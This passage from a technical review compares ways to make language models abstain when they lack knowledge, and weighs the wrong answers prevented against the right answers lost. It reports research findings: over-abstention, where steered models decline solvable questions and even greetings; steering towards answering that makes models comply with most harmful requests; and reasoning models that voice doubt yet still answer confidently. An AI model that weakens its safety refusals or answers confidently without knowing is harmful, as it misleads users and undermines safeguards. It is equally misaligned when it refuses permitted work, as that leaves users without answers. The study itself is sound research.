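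Under the scoring rule from the first section, a remedy that prevents *W* wrong answers and loses *R* right ones changes the total score by *L* × *W* − *R*, so it helps only if the penalty *L* is greater than *R*/*W*. This ratio was about 1 for strong steering of Gemma 3 27B towards abstention. For CASAL, the fine-tuning method of Yang and colleagues, it was about 0.05 on PopQA, where most questions were unknown, and 0.86 on the TriviaQA web questions, where most were known. It was about 0.23 when GPT-5 abstained because two of its answers disagreed.

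### Comparing methods at the same coverage

A model can have a low hallucination rate simply because it rarely answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives false answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%. But the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so we can't tell from these rates which model abstains better.

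Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods only at equal coverage. Training can reduce the number of wrong answers in two ways, by withholding them or by correcting them:

wrong answers left = wrong answers at first − net corrections − wrong answers withheld.

In the made-up example from the first section, the model began with 40 wrong answers. After the remedy, it withheld 30 of them and corrected none, so 10 of the 60 answers it still gave were wrong. If training had also corrected 5 of those 10, only 5 would be wrong at the same coverage, but the model would be no better at choosing when to abstain.

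One test compared TruthRL with selectors on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL is a reinforcement-learning method that gives a model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A selector lets the model write its answer without this training and withholds it if a confidence score is too low. On average, the untrained model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. It had been wrong on 84.6% of those declined by a selector using semantic entropy, and on 59.5% of those declined by one using the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

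TruthRL and the semantic-entropy selector both lost about 19 right answers for every 100 wrong ones they withheld, while the selector that uses less compute lost 68. These ratios make every method look better than it is, because models of this size get most PopQA questions wrong, so even random abstention would withhold mostly wrong answers. The comparison between methods still holds. TruthRL produced fewer errors than the selectors because training had improved its answers, correcting more than it spoiled by about 5% of the questions it answered.

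A developer can get the same improvement by training only for accuracy and adding a selector afterwards. With R-Tuning, the early fine-tuning method described above, 29.0% of the answers given were wrong. At the same coverage, a probe-based selector lowered the error rate to 24.8% with the untrained model and 20.9% with the accuracy-trained one. TruthRL's error rate was 26.9%. Again at the same coverage, the selector's was 31.5% with the untrained model and 26.0% with the accuracy-trained one. This small lead over TruthRL comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on average on the other two.

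The selector also makes it easier to choose how often the model abstains, because an engineer only has to change the cut-off. TruthRL sets this through the reward used in training. If it gives *a* points for abstaining, and *p* is the probability that the model's answer is correct, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* − (1 − *p*) > *a*, or *p* > (1 + *a*)/2. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models with *a* at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which puts the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. Coverage should have fallen a great deal as the threshold rose, but it varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The selector's drawback is that the model has to write an answer before the selector can withhold it, so abstaining saves no computation.

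### What ungated steering costs

Finding a better direction may not make steering more selective. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals and responses to incomplete requests, and found a different direction for each. Yet steering along any of these directions gave nearly the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model declined.

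Steering towards abstention can make a model abstain during small talk. Lim and colleagues applied their shared abstention direction to 50 conversational openers, which contain nothing to be uncertain about. Abstention rose from 8–14% to 64–90% across the three models. When greeted with "Hey man, what's up?", the steered Llama replied that there was no earlier conversation or context. Steering with a random direction of the same length left abstention at 4–10%.

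The harm from steering also depends on the layer. When Pramono and colleagues steered Gemma on video questions that had definite answers, abstention rose from 24% to 57% at layer 35 but stayed at about 24% at layer 17. An engineer who tunes only for more abstention would therefore choose layer 35, even though it does more harm.

### Steering only where a probe fires

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested gated steering on mathematics problems. The benchmark has 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which lack necessary information or contain a contradiction. In one variant, the task is to count the possible number plates when each has two different letters and the two letters must be the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170.

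The researchers fitted two linear probes to a model's activations as it wrote its reply. The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is unsolvable. The verbalisation probe predicts whether the reply treats it as unsolvable. Labels for the verbalisation probe came from a larger language model, which agreed closely with two human annotators. For the number-plate problem, the knowledge probe predicted "unsolvable" and the verbalisation probe predicted "solvable", which matches the model's mistake of treating an unsolvable problem as solvable. The table gives each probe's AUROC on new problems and the cosine between the two directions.

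| Model | Knowledge | Verbalisation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

The cosines correspond to angles of about 50 to 75 degrees, so the two directions are related but clearly different. Verbalisation is easier to predict, as expected, since the verdict is already in the text towards the end of a reply. In the DeepSeek model, the knowledge probe worked about equally well throughout the written reasoning, while the verbalisation probe started out worse and became better partway through. A gate based on the knowledge probe could therefore act early in the reasoning.

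Xiros and colleagues steered the model by adding the knowledge direction, the verbalisation direction or a combination of both to the activations at a given layer. The strength, *m*, is a multiple of the average length of the residual stream vector at that layer. They tested 280 solvable and 280 unsolvable problems. Without steering, Qwen3-4B Instruct abstained on about 1% of the solvable problems. As *m* increased, abstention on these problems rose to between 60% and 80% for the verbalisation and combined directions.

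The gated version adds the vector only at tokens where the knowledge probe gives a probability above 0.5. Abstention on solvable problems then fell back to near its original level, while the model still abstained on many unsolvable problems for which it would otherwise have made up an answer. Steering along the combined direction worked best in the 4-billion-parameter model, but the knowledge direction alone did better in the 30-billion-parameter model.

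This is the clearest evidence that a gate can prevent most of the loss of correct answers caused by steering, but it probably overstates how selective the gate would be on new problems. The benchmark has only 313 solvable problems, so most of the 280 in the steering test had probably also been used to train the probe. On held-out problems, the probe's AUROC is only moderate, at 0.79. If its scores were normally distributed with equal variance for solvable and unsolvable problems, a threshold with equal error rates for the two groups would trigger steering on about 28% of the tokens in solvable problems.

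The success is also limited to one model family. In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering changed the probes' readings but had no measurable effect on abstention, with or without the gate. The task was mathematics rather than factual recall, so the evidence that a problem is unsolvable is in the problem itself, as in the payphone question.

### A gate that scales the push

The gate of Xiros and colleagues makes a new decision at every token of the reply. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, instead compute one gate value during prefill, before the model writes anything. They worked mainly with LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, which answers questions about images. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that were more active when the model correctly abstained, and others that were more active when it correctly answered.

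Let *u* be the average value of the top three abstention features at the last token of the prompt. The gate value *g* and the steered activations are

*g* = σ((*u* − *τ*)/*T*),

*h′* = *h* + *g* *α* (*a* − *c*).

Here *a* is the sum of the directions of the three abstention features, *c* is the same sum for the three features associated with answering, and *α* is the maximum strength. The threshold *τ* is halfway between the average *u* for prompts that call for abstention and the average *u* for prompts that call for an answer. *T* is a quarter of the distance between those averages.

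At the average for unanswerable prompts, (*u* − *τ*)/*T* is 2 and *g* is 0.88. At the average for answerable prompts, they are −2 and 0.12. The researchers used a strength of 5 for their first benchmark, so a typical unanswerable prompt gets a push of 4.4. A typical answerable prompt still gets a push of 0.6, because the gate never closes completely. The software applies the push to the activations of every prompt token but not to those of the reply. This adds about 1% to the running time.

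The first benchmark, UNK-VQA, consists of multiple-choice questions about images, with "Unanswerable" as one of the options. The researchers also tested the method on text, using Qwen3.5-2B and three sets of mathematics problems. The table's last column shows the loss in correct answers divided by the gain in abstention on unanswerable questions, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

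| Test and method | Right answers on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Right answers lost per false one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Images, LLaVA** | | | |
| No intervention | 37.5% | 33.2% | |
| Gated feature steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 0.35 |
| Steering along raw activation directions | 33.1% | 45.2% | 0.37 |
| Fixed bonus for "Unanswerable" | 29.4% | 53.8% | 0.39 |
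| Model's own true-or-false judgement | 30.4% | 48.5% | 0.46 |
| Instruction to abstain | 6.1% | 93.8% | 0.52 |
| **Mathematics, Qwen3.5-2B** | | | |
| No intervention | 71.3% | 71.0% | |
| Gated feature steering | 69.2% | 88.2% | 0.12 |
| Entropy of the answer's tokens | 68.0% | 86.0% | 0.22 |
| Instruction to abstain | 67.5% | 82.4% | 0.33 |
| Gated steering and instruction | 50.7% | 93.2% | 0.93 |

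Gated steering has the lowest ratio in both tests. On images, however, its lead over much simpler methods is small. The fixed bonus adds 2 to the model's score for the "Unanswerable" option, whatever the image shows, so the model abstains when that option was already close to winning. Hasanov and colleagues summarise the two rates by their harmonic mean, which is 38.7 for gated steering and 38.0 for the bonus. The 95% interval for gated steering runs from 38.0 to 39.5. (The bonus of 2 was the best in a sweep on the test questions, which favours it slightly. The main comparison in the paper uses a bonus of 1, which did worse.)

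It is also unclear how much the gate contributes. The published ablations change the features and the type of steering but keep the gate. With random features, the harmonic mean was 35.6, almost the same as without steering (35.2), so the chosen features do matter. The closest thing to a test of uniform steering is the version with raw activation directions, whose formula does not include the gate:

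| Layer and strength | Right answers on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, strength 1 | 22.1% | 65.1% |
| Layer 16, strength 3 | 1.6% | 95.8% |
| Layer 16, strength 5 | 0.1% | 99.5% |
| Layer 24, strength 1 | 34.2% | 43.1% |
| Layer 24, strength 3 | 33.1% | 45.2% |
| Layer 24, strength 5 | 27.3% | 53.7% |

A steering strength of 3 is enough to make the model decline almost every question at layer 16 but does little damage at layer 24. Gated feature steering at layer 24 kept 31.5% of right answers at a strength of 5 and 29.5% at a strength of 7. Its effect changes more gradually with strength, though either the gate or the different steering directions could explain this.

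The ratios in the earlier table depend on the mix of questions, as CASAL's do. If nine out of ten questions have answers, each ratio becomes nine times as high. Gated steering then loses about 1.1 right answers per false one prevented in mathematics and 3.2 on images, so it lowers the score at *L* = 1 in both cases. (The true cost is somewhat lower, because the calculation leaves out any wrong answers to answerable questions that the method also prevents.)

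### Whether an instruction does as well

An instruction to abstain is easy to write and needs no access to the model's activations. Xiros and colleagues tested several, including one to solve the problem or state that it was unsolvable, and another which added that the problem was very likely unsolvable. Both raised abstention on unsolvable problems in all seven models, including Gemma and Llama, where steering had failed. Abstention on solvable problems stayed low.

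The probe results suggest why. In Gemma, the first instruction changed the verbalisation probe's classification of 37% of the unsolvable problems, but the knowledge probe's classification of only 9%. The instruction therefore seems to affect whether the model states that a problem is unsolvable more than it affects the information behind that statement.

Hasanov and colleagues found less consistent results. On UNK-VQA, their instruction made LLaVA decline almost every question, and its share of right answers fell from 37.5% to 6.1%. The same instruction hardly affected Qwen3.5-2B on the same benchmark. The model's abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, and its share of right answers fell from 43.4% to 43.0%. Gated steering raised Qwen's abstention to 50.9% but reduced its right answers to 32.4%.

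On MM-UPD, another image benchmark, the instruction did better than steering. The benchmark pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, and a pair counts as correct only if the model answers the first correctly and abstains on the second. The table gives the percentage of pairs that LLaVA got right.

| Method | Right option missing | Options don't fit the question | Question doesn't fit the image | Average |
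|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 | 38.4 |
| Gated steering | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 | 44.4 |
| Instruction to abstain | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 46.8 |
| Gated steering and instruction | 39.5 | 55.5 | 52.5 | 49.2 |
| Threshold on token probability | 41.3 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 48.1 |

Hasanov and colleagues write that steering improved on the instruction in all three parts, but their figures show this only for questions that don't fit the image. Combining steering with the instruction gave the best average, but its 95% interval, from 46.5 to 51.5, includes the averages for the instruction alone and for the simple threshold on token probability. Steering did worst when the right option was missing. The question and the image fit together in that case, and the features mostly detected mismatches.

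An instruction can therefore be as good as gated steering, but its effect is hard to predict. Moon's experiments with one added line also support this. An instruction is still worth trying first, as long as the engineer counts the correct answers it loses on real questions. If it loses too many, the engineer can reword it, but unlike steering or a selector, it has no numerical setting to lower. Steering is most useful where the instruction has too little effect, as with Qwen on images. Using both at full strength can be worse than using either alone, as the mathematics results show.

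### Side effects on safety refusals

Changing how readily a model abstains can also change how readily it declines harmful requests. Lim and colleagues steered three models towards answering, as an engineer might if a model abstained too often, and tested them on 100 harmful requests. The models answered 72 to 100% of the requests, compared with 1 to 5% before steering. Steering in a random direction left the rate at 1 to 9%. The direction towards answering weakened refusals even though the researchers had computed it only from harmless questions.

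The abstention direction partly overlapped with the one for safety refusal, with a cosine between 0.25 and 0.68. Steering towards the abstention direction produced replies mostly about missing information, while steering towards the refusal direction produced replies about harm. Removing the shared part from the abstention direction reduced the side effect considerably in Qwen and Gemma but hardly at all in Llama. Even with this precaution, a developer who changes abstention therefore has to test safety refusals again.

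*Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026) found more separation between abstention and safety refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine between their directions averaged 0.05 across layers and never exceeded 0.18. Intervening on the safety direction removed most safety refusals but barely changed abstention, which went from 82% to 88%. This is compatible with the result of Lim and colleagues, who intervened on the abstention direction and measured safety refusals. The abstention direction may influence safety refusals more than the safety direction influences abstention.

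Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found the opposite asymmetry. In their matched prompts, the two kinds of refusal shared a dominant direction, and what they learned from safety refusals carried over to abstention better than the reverse. The studies computed their directions from different prompts, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their safety direction may partly reflect the topics of the harmful requests, so it is too early to say how closely the two mechanisms are linked. Itai and colleagues also found that steering with a direction for one cause of abstention affected the others.

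Fine-tuning can have similar side effects. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) describes a trade-off between truthfulness and safety refusal during training, and proposes protecting the features related to refusal while the other weights change. Safety refusals did not fall when Li and Gu trained a model on the payphone question, so the side effect is not inevitable. CASAL should also be tested for it, because the method pushes the model away from abstaining on known questions and its published tests of general ability do not cover safety refusals.

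### General ability and the overall costs

Most steering studies test abstention and little else. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026), a method for reducing toxic text and mentions of unwanted topics, sets a better example for testing. It measured general knowledge with MMLU and fluency with Wikipedia text at every steering strength, so readers can see how much ability the model loses with each reduction in toxic text.

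Their gate is also finer than the ones above. It changes an individual activation only if that activation reliably distinguishes toxic from harmless text and its current value is more typical of toxic text. With the same loss of general ability allowed, an existing gate reduced toxic continuations in Gemma 3 4B from 6.5% to 3.5%, and adding the finer gate reduced them to 0.5%. The same idea might help steering towards abstention lose fewer correct answers, since many activations on a familiar name would already be in the normal range and need no change.

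The table below shows how many correct answers are lost with each of the main methods. The figures come from different models and questions, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Effect on hallucination | Over-abstention or lost right answers | General ability | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated steering (Lim and colleagues) | Abstention on subjective, ambiguous and time-sensitive questions rose from 0–44% to 88–98% | Models abstained on 88–93% of TriviaQA questions they had answered | Abstention in small talk rose to 64–90% | Whether the lost answers were right |
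| Ungated steering (Xiros and colleagues, Qwen3-4B) | No separate figure | Abstention on solvable problems rose from 1% to about 60–80% | Not tested | Factual recall |
| Gated steering (Xiros and colleagues) | More abstention on unsolvable problems in two Qwen models, no effect in Gemma or Llama | Close to the original 1% in Qwen | Not tested | Factual recall; accuracy of the remaining answers |
| Gated steering (Hasanov and colleagues, LLaVA on UNK-VQA) | Failures to abstain on unanswerable questions fell from 67% to 50% | Right answers fell from 37.5% to 31.5% | Not tested | The gate's own contribution |
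| Instruction to abstain (Hasanov and colleagues, same test) | Failures to abstain fell from 67% to 6% | Right answers fell from 37.5% to 6.1% | Not tested | Questions without an abstain option |
| CASAL (Yang and colleagues, PopQA) | Answers to unknown questions fell from 74% to 23% | Accuracy on known questions fell from 91% to 84% | MMLU unchanged at 68% | Safety refusals; long answers; reasoning models |
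| Accuracy training and a selector (Zhang and colleagues) | 26.0% of answers wrong, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL at the same coverage | Adjustable through the cut-off | Not tested | Larger models; tasks other than factual questions |
| Prefill gate that blocks the question (Ren and colleagues) | Average F1 of 88.8 for detecting unanswerable questions | Possibly about 30% of answerable questions on one dataset | Unchanged for questions that pass | The same model with an instruction to abstain |

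## Whether the methods hold on new questions, larger models and longer conversations

Most of the figures in the last section come from short questions much like those used to build each method, and from models with at most 31 billion parameters. Real users ask about anything, refer back to earlier messages and want long answers, often from much larger models. Detectors keep much of their accuracy on new data if the questions are unanswerable for the same reason as before, but their cut-offs often have to change. There is much less evidence that detection improves the final result, especially in conversations. The leading commercial models have become far more reliable on factual questions, but the best-scoring one still guesses wrongly on about half of the questions it can't answer correctly.

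A question such as "Who is Roman Lewandowicz?" is an easy case for a detector because the prompt contains the unfamiliar name and the question has no other problem. In a conversation, the user might name him once and ask "Where was he born?" three messages later. In a long answer, the model might invent a name in the second paragraph, after a prefill gate has let the question through.

A detector can also learn the style of its training questions instead of whether they are answerable. Kamiński and colleagues give the example of SelfAware and a similar dataset, KUQ, which both take their answerable questions from quiz collections and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere. A classifier given only the words of the questions was trained on one dataset and scored an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. A probe could therefore transfer between the two datasets just by recognising the style of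 quiz questions.

### New data

*You Only Pass Once* tested how well a model's judgement of whether a passage contains the answer to a question holds on new data. The researchers used four datasets: SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. They built each detector on one dataset and tested it on all four, using 2,000 test questions from each, half of them unanswerable.

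They compared a difference-in-means direction with two trained versions of the same judgement: a small network that edits the activations at three layers, and a set of LoRA weights. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Same dataset | New dataset | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% | 2 |
| Trained activation edit | 84.2% | 67.8% | 16 |
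| LoRA weights | 91.2% | 68.9% | 22 |
| Asking the model, no training | 71.3% | 71.3% | none |

LoRA did best on the dataset it was trained on, but on new data both trained versions did worse than simply asking the model. The direction lost only 2 to 3 points in all four models tested, while the trained versions lost 13 to 25.

The comparison favours the direction, though, because the researchers reset its cut-off for each new dataset to the median score of unlabelled questions. This flagged half of the questions, the same share that were unanswerable. The trained versions' cut-offs were not adjusted, so part of their shortfall may come from a misplaced cut-off rather than a poorer ranking. The median would also be a bad choice where far fewer than half of the questions are unanswerable, because it would still flag half.

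Most of the direction's advantage over asking the model comes from MuSiQue. On SQuAD 2.0, asking was correct 85.6% of the time, and directions from the other datasets were correct 83.7 to 85.2% of the time. CASAL seemed to transfer at least as well as other forms of fine-tuning, but that test did not compare it with a fixed direction used only for reading.

Kamiński and colleagues tested probes on different reasons for abstaining, using six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Probes for maths problems that lack a necessary quantity scored 0.77 to 0.97 on a second set of such problems. Probes for passages that lack the answer scored 0.77 to 0.90 on a second set of passages. Probes trained on SelfAware scored about 0.995 on SelfAware itself but only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths sets.

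Models may still represent the two kinds of question in partly the same way. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that was predictable from the question's words, transfer from SelfAware to maths rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. Even so, an engineer should train a detector on every kind of question it has to catch. None of these datasets was designed to test unfamiliar names.

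Transfer between languages looks better. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained probes on English or Hindi and tested them on "Hinglish", a mixture of the two. The probes detected wrong answers about a given passage with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.99 in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The results for the Hindi-trained probes are probably too high, because Singh made the Hinglish questions by replacing words in the Hindi questions those probes were trained on. For Mistral, the scoring counted fewer than 1% of the Hinglish answers as right, so its AUROC depends on at most about 20 right answers.

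### When steering disturbs the gate

*You Only Pass Once* found that steering a model towards better answers can interfere with a gate on the same model, because steering changes the activations that the gate uses. The researchers trained the small editing network to choose the more plausible of two explanations, then tested the gate on HellaSwag, a dataset about everyday situations. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the edit lowered the gate's AUROC from 0.919 to 0.836.

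To repair the damage, they trained another small network, *M*, to reconstruct the original activations from the edited ones. Training minimises

average of ‖*M*(*h*ₑ) − *h*‖²,

where *h* is the activation vector without the edit and *h*ₑ is the vector with it. The gate then reads *M*(*h*ₑ) instead of *h*ₑ. Training *M* requires running each example with and without the edit, but no labels. The AUROC rose to 0.888, which recovers 0.052 of the 0.083 lost, or 63%.

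The edit interfered less with the gate in larger models. It lowered the gate's score by 0.031 with 3 billion parameters and by 0.016 with 7 billion, so the interference may matter little in even larger models. An engineer can also avoid it by having the gate read a layer before the first edit, though the signal may be weaker there, or by running the prompt a second time without the edit.

The researchers trained the edits for the four passage datasets only on answerable questions, and the edited models also largely stopped abstaining on their own. The gate usually more than made up for this. But on the full version of MuSiQue, the unmodified 3-billion-parameter model responded correctly 48% of the time, compared with 42 to 47% when it had a gate and any of three kinds of edit.

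### Conversations

Kamiński and colleagues also wrote 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. The task is to solve a school maths problem, or to write a short computer program or a sentence that states certain facts. After each user message, a label records whether the model has enough information yet.

Probes trained on single questions failed on conversations with several messages. In three of the four models tested, they scored only 0.20 to 0.55 at the middle and late layers, where they normally work best. They would have classified the information as sufficient one or two messages too early in 74 to 98% of conversations.

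Probes trained on conversations scored about 0.93, but predicting from the message's position alone scored about the same, because later messages are more likely to complete the task. When the researchers compared only messages at the same position, the probes scored 0.76 to 0.86, and a classifier given only the user's words did about as well.

They then used these probes as a gate. When the gate fired, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering, and a simulated user replied with one of the missing pieces. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended with a correct result.

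| Policy | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Questions at random moments | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Probe gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Gate that knows the true labels | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Recap of all user messages | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

The gate's timing was good, with 74 to 88% of its interventions coming when information was missing, compared with 54 to 58% for random ones. But the main result was negative by the criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. The gate was significantly better than no intervention in Granite and Gemma, significantly worse in Qwen, and not clearly different in Ministral. Repeating the user's messages before the final answer worked much better in Qwen and Granite.

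A better detector would have helped little, because the gate that used the true labels did at most 8 points better than the probe gate. Answering too early also did little harm in these tasks, since the model usually corrected its answer once it received the missing pieces.

The result is strong evidence against using such a gate to decide when to ask clarifying questions, but only indirect evidence about whether a model should abstain when asked about unfamiliar people. The users in these conversations had the missing information, whereas someone who asks about an obscure footballer usually lacks it and may leave with the model's first answer.

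### Long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, scored every token as the model generated it, so that software could detect an invented name, date or reference partway through an answer.

The training data came from models' detailed answers about research topics, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, another language model, checked each name, date and citation with a web search. In a test with 904 planted errors, it found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details, so the labels it produced contain some mistakes.

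A detail's score is the highest probe score among its tokens. The maximum makes sense because an error can be in a single token, such as the last digits of "born in 2002".

On long answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, a linear probe for detecting invented details had an AUROC of 0.87. Adding LoRA weights raised this to 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported details, the probe with LoRA caught 72% of the invented ones. In an answer with 40 supported details and 10 invented ones, it would catch about 7 of the invented details and wrongly flag 4 of the supported ones.

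If each correct detail had an independent 10% chance of triggering a false alarm, an answer with 40 correct details would have only a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰) of triggering none. Software should therefore not discard a long answer at the first warning. It would be better to mark the doubtful details or look them up.

The study also tested directly whether results on short answers carry over to long ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on short quiz answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers did. When both were tested on short answers, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones. High scores on short answers are therefore a poor guide to performance on long answers unless the training data includes some long answers.

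The weights added in the LoRA version can change what the model writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, they lowered accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, from 70.9% to 63.4%. When training also penalised changes in the model's output probabilities, accuracy was 71.2% and the AUROC stayed at 0.89.

Obeso and colleagues tried abstention only on short questions from SimpleQA. The software stopped the answer and printed an abstention if any token scored above 0.5. The counts of right and wrong answers below are calculated from their percentages.

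| Model | Questions answered | Accuracy among answered | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 |
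| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 |

In the largest model, the detector prevented 45 wrong answers per 100 questions but also lost 12 right ones, more than half of the model's right answers. The score with a penalty of *L* = 1 rose from −34 to about 0, which is no better than always abstaining. In Qwen, nearly nine in ten of the remaining answers were wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider the method impractical in its current form because it loses right answers.

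### Reasoning models

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that models that write out their working notice less often that a question has no answer. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. They compared two reasoning models, with 70 and 32 billion parameters, each with the ordinary chat model it was trained from.

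The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average and did worse even on maths and science, the subjects they had trained on most. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still ended with a definite answer. Giving one of them more reasoning tokens raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

Versions of another model, Tülu 3, saved during its training suggest a cause. Training on example replies and preferences mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing details. Abstention then fell in the final stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify as correct. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues, since such a reward gives no credit for abstaining.

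A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing much over-abstention. The language model that classified the replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, but its errors are unlikely to explain a drop this large and consistent.

These models are now several generations old, but newer work found the same problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models contain information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, tested 12 reasoning models on four sets of maths problems that lacked necessary information. Average abstention on these sets was 0.5 to 9%. Instructing the models to express doubt or to criticise the question made almost no difference on three sets and raised abstention to 12 to 15% on the fourth.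 The success of instructions in other studies therefore does not extend to every reasoning model.

Xie and colleagues also tried a gate that reads the written reasoning instead of the activations. It looks for 102 phrases such as "impossible to determine" and computes

*u* = (number of such phrases so far) / (number of tokens so far)

every 250 tokens. To choose a cut-off, they ran the model on ordinary, solvable problems and recorded the highest value of *u* for each. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 99 such problems, the cut-off is the 95th smallest of these values. This guarantee holds only if new solvable problems resemble the old ones, so they tested the rule on different data.

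The table shows how often this rule and a linear probe wrongly stopped the model on solvable problems. The target rate for both was 5%. The first two datasets were fairly similar to the calibration data, but the last two were not.

| Model and method | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, linear probe | 3% | 4% | 31% | 31% |
| DeepSeek 14B, phrase counting | 9% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
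| Qwen3-14B, linear probe | 6% | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B, phrase counting | 4% | 7% | 6% | 6% |

On the two less similar datasets, the probe stopped far too many solvable problems, although it also caught more of the unsolvable ones (88 to 98%, compared with 76 to 86% for phrase counting). Phrase counting is therefore safer when new questions may differ from the old ones, and it doesn't need access to the activations. However, it depends on the model expressing uncertainty in writing, and the test did not cover factual recall.

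Li and Gu greatly increased abstention in small Qwen3 models with a single payphone question, showing that answering without knowing the answer is not inherent in reasoning models.

### Model size

Making a model larger does not by itself improve abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in average abstention between versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The methods therefore matter for large models too, but researchers have tested them mostly on small ones. The table covers the main studies discussed so far.

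| Approach | Model sizes tested | Result at or near the largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards abstention | 1.5 to 31 billion | Worked in Qwen3-30B, no measurable effect in Gemma 4 31B |
| Fine-tuning for abstention | Mostly 1.7 to 8 billion | Much more abstention at 8 billion, with some loss of right answers |
| Prefill gate | 0.5 to 12 billion, probes alone up to 31 billion | At 12 billion, better than no gate but worse than an instruction |
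| Detection of invented details during the answer | 7 to 70 billion | AUROC of 0.90 at 70 billion, but many right answers lost |

Detection seems to hold up better than steering as models grow. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models were more accurate, although larger models' answers were also harder to check. Steering results vary more, and model size alone does not predict whether steering will work. For example, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 resisted an intervention that worked on the 2-billion-parameter version, while gentle steering had a large effect on Gemma 3 27B.

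Fine-tuning is the most likely of the three approaches to work on large models, because developers such as Meta already use it on them. But the published comparisons between fine-tuning methods come from small models, and the methods could rank differently on larger ones.

### Current leading models

Outsiders can't probe or steer the leading commercial models, but they can measure how often these models answer wrongly. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule used above with *L* = 1. Its hallucination rate is

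wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions),

so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. It is not the share of all questions that a model gets wrong.

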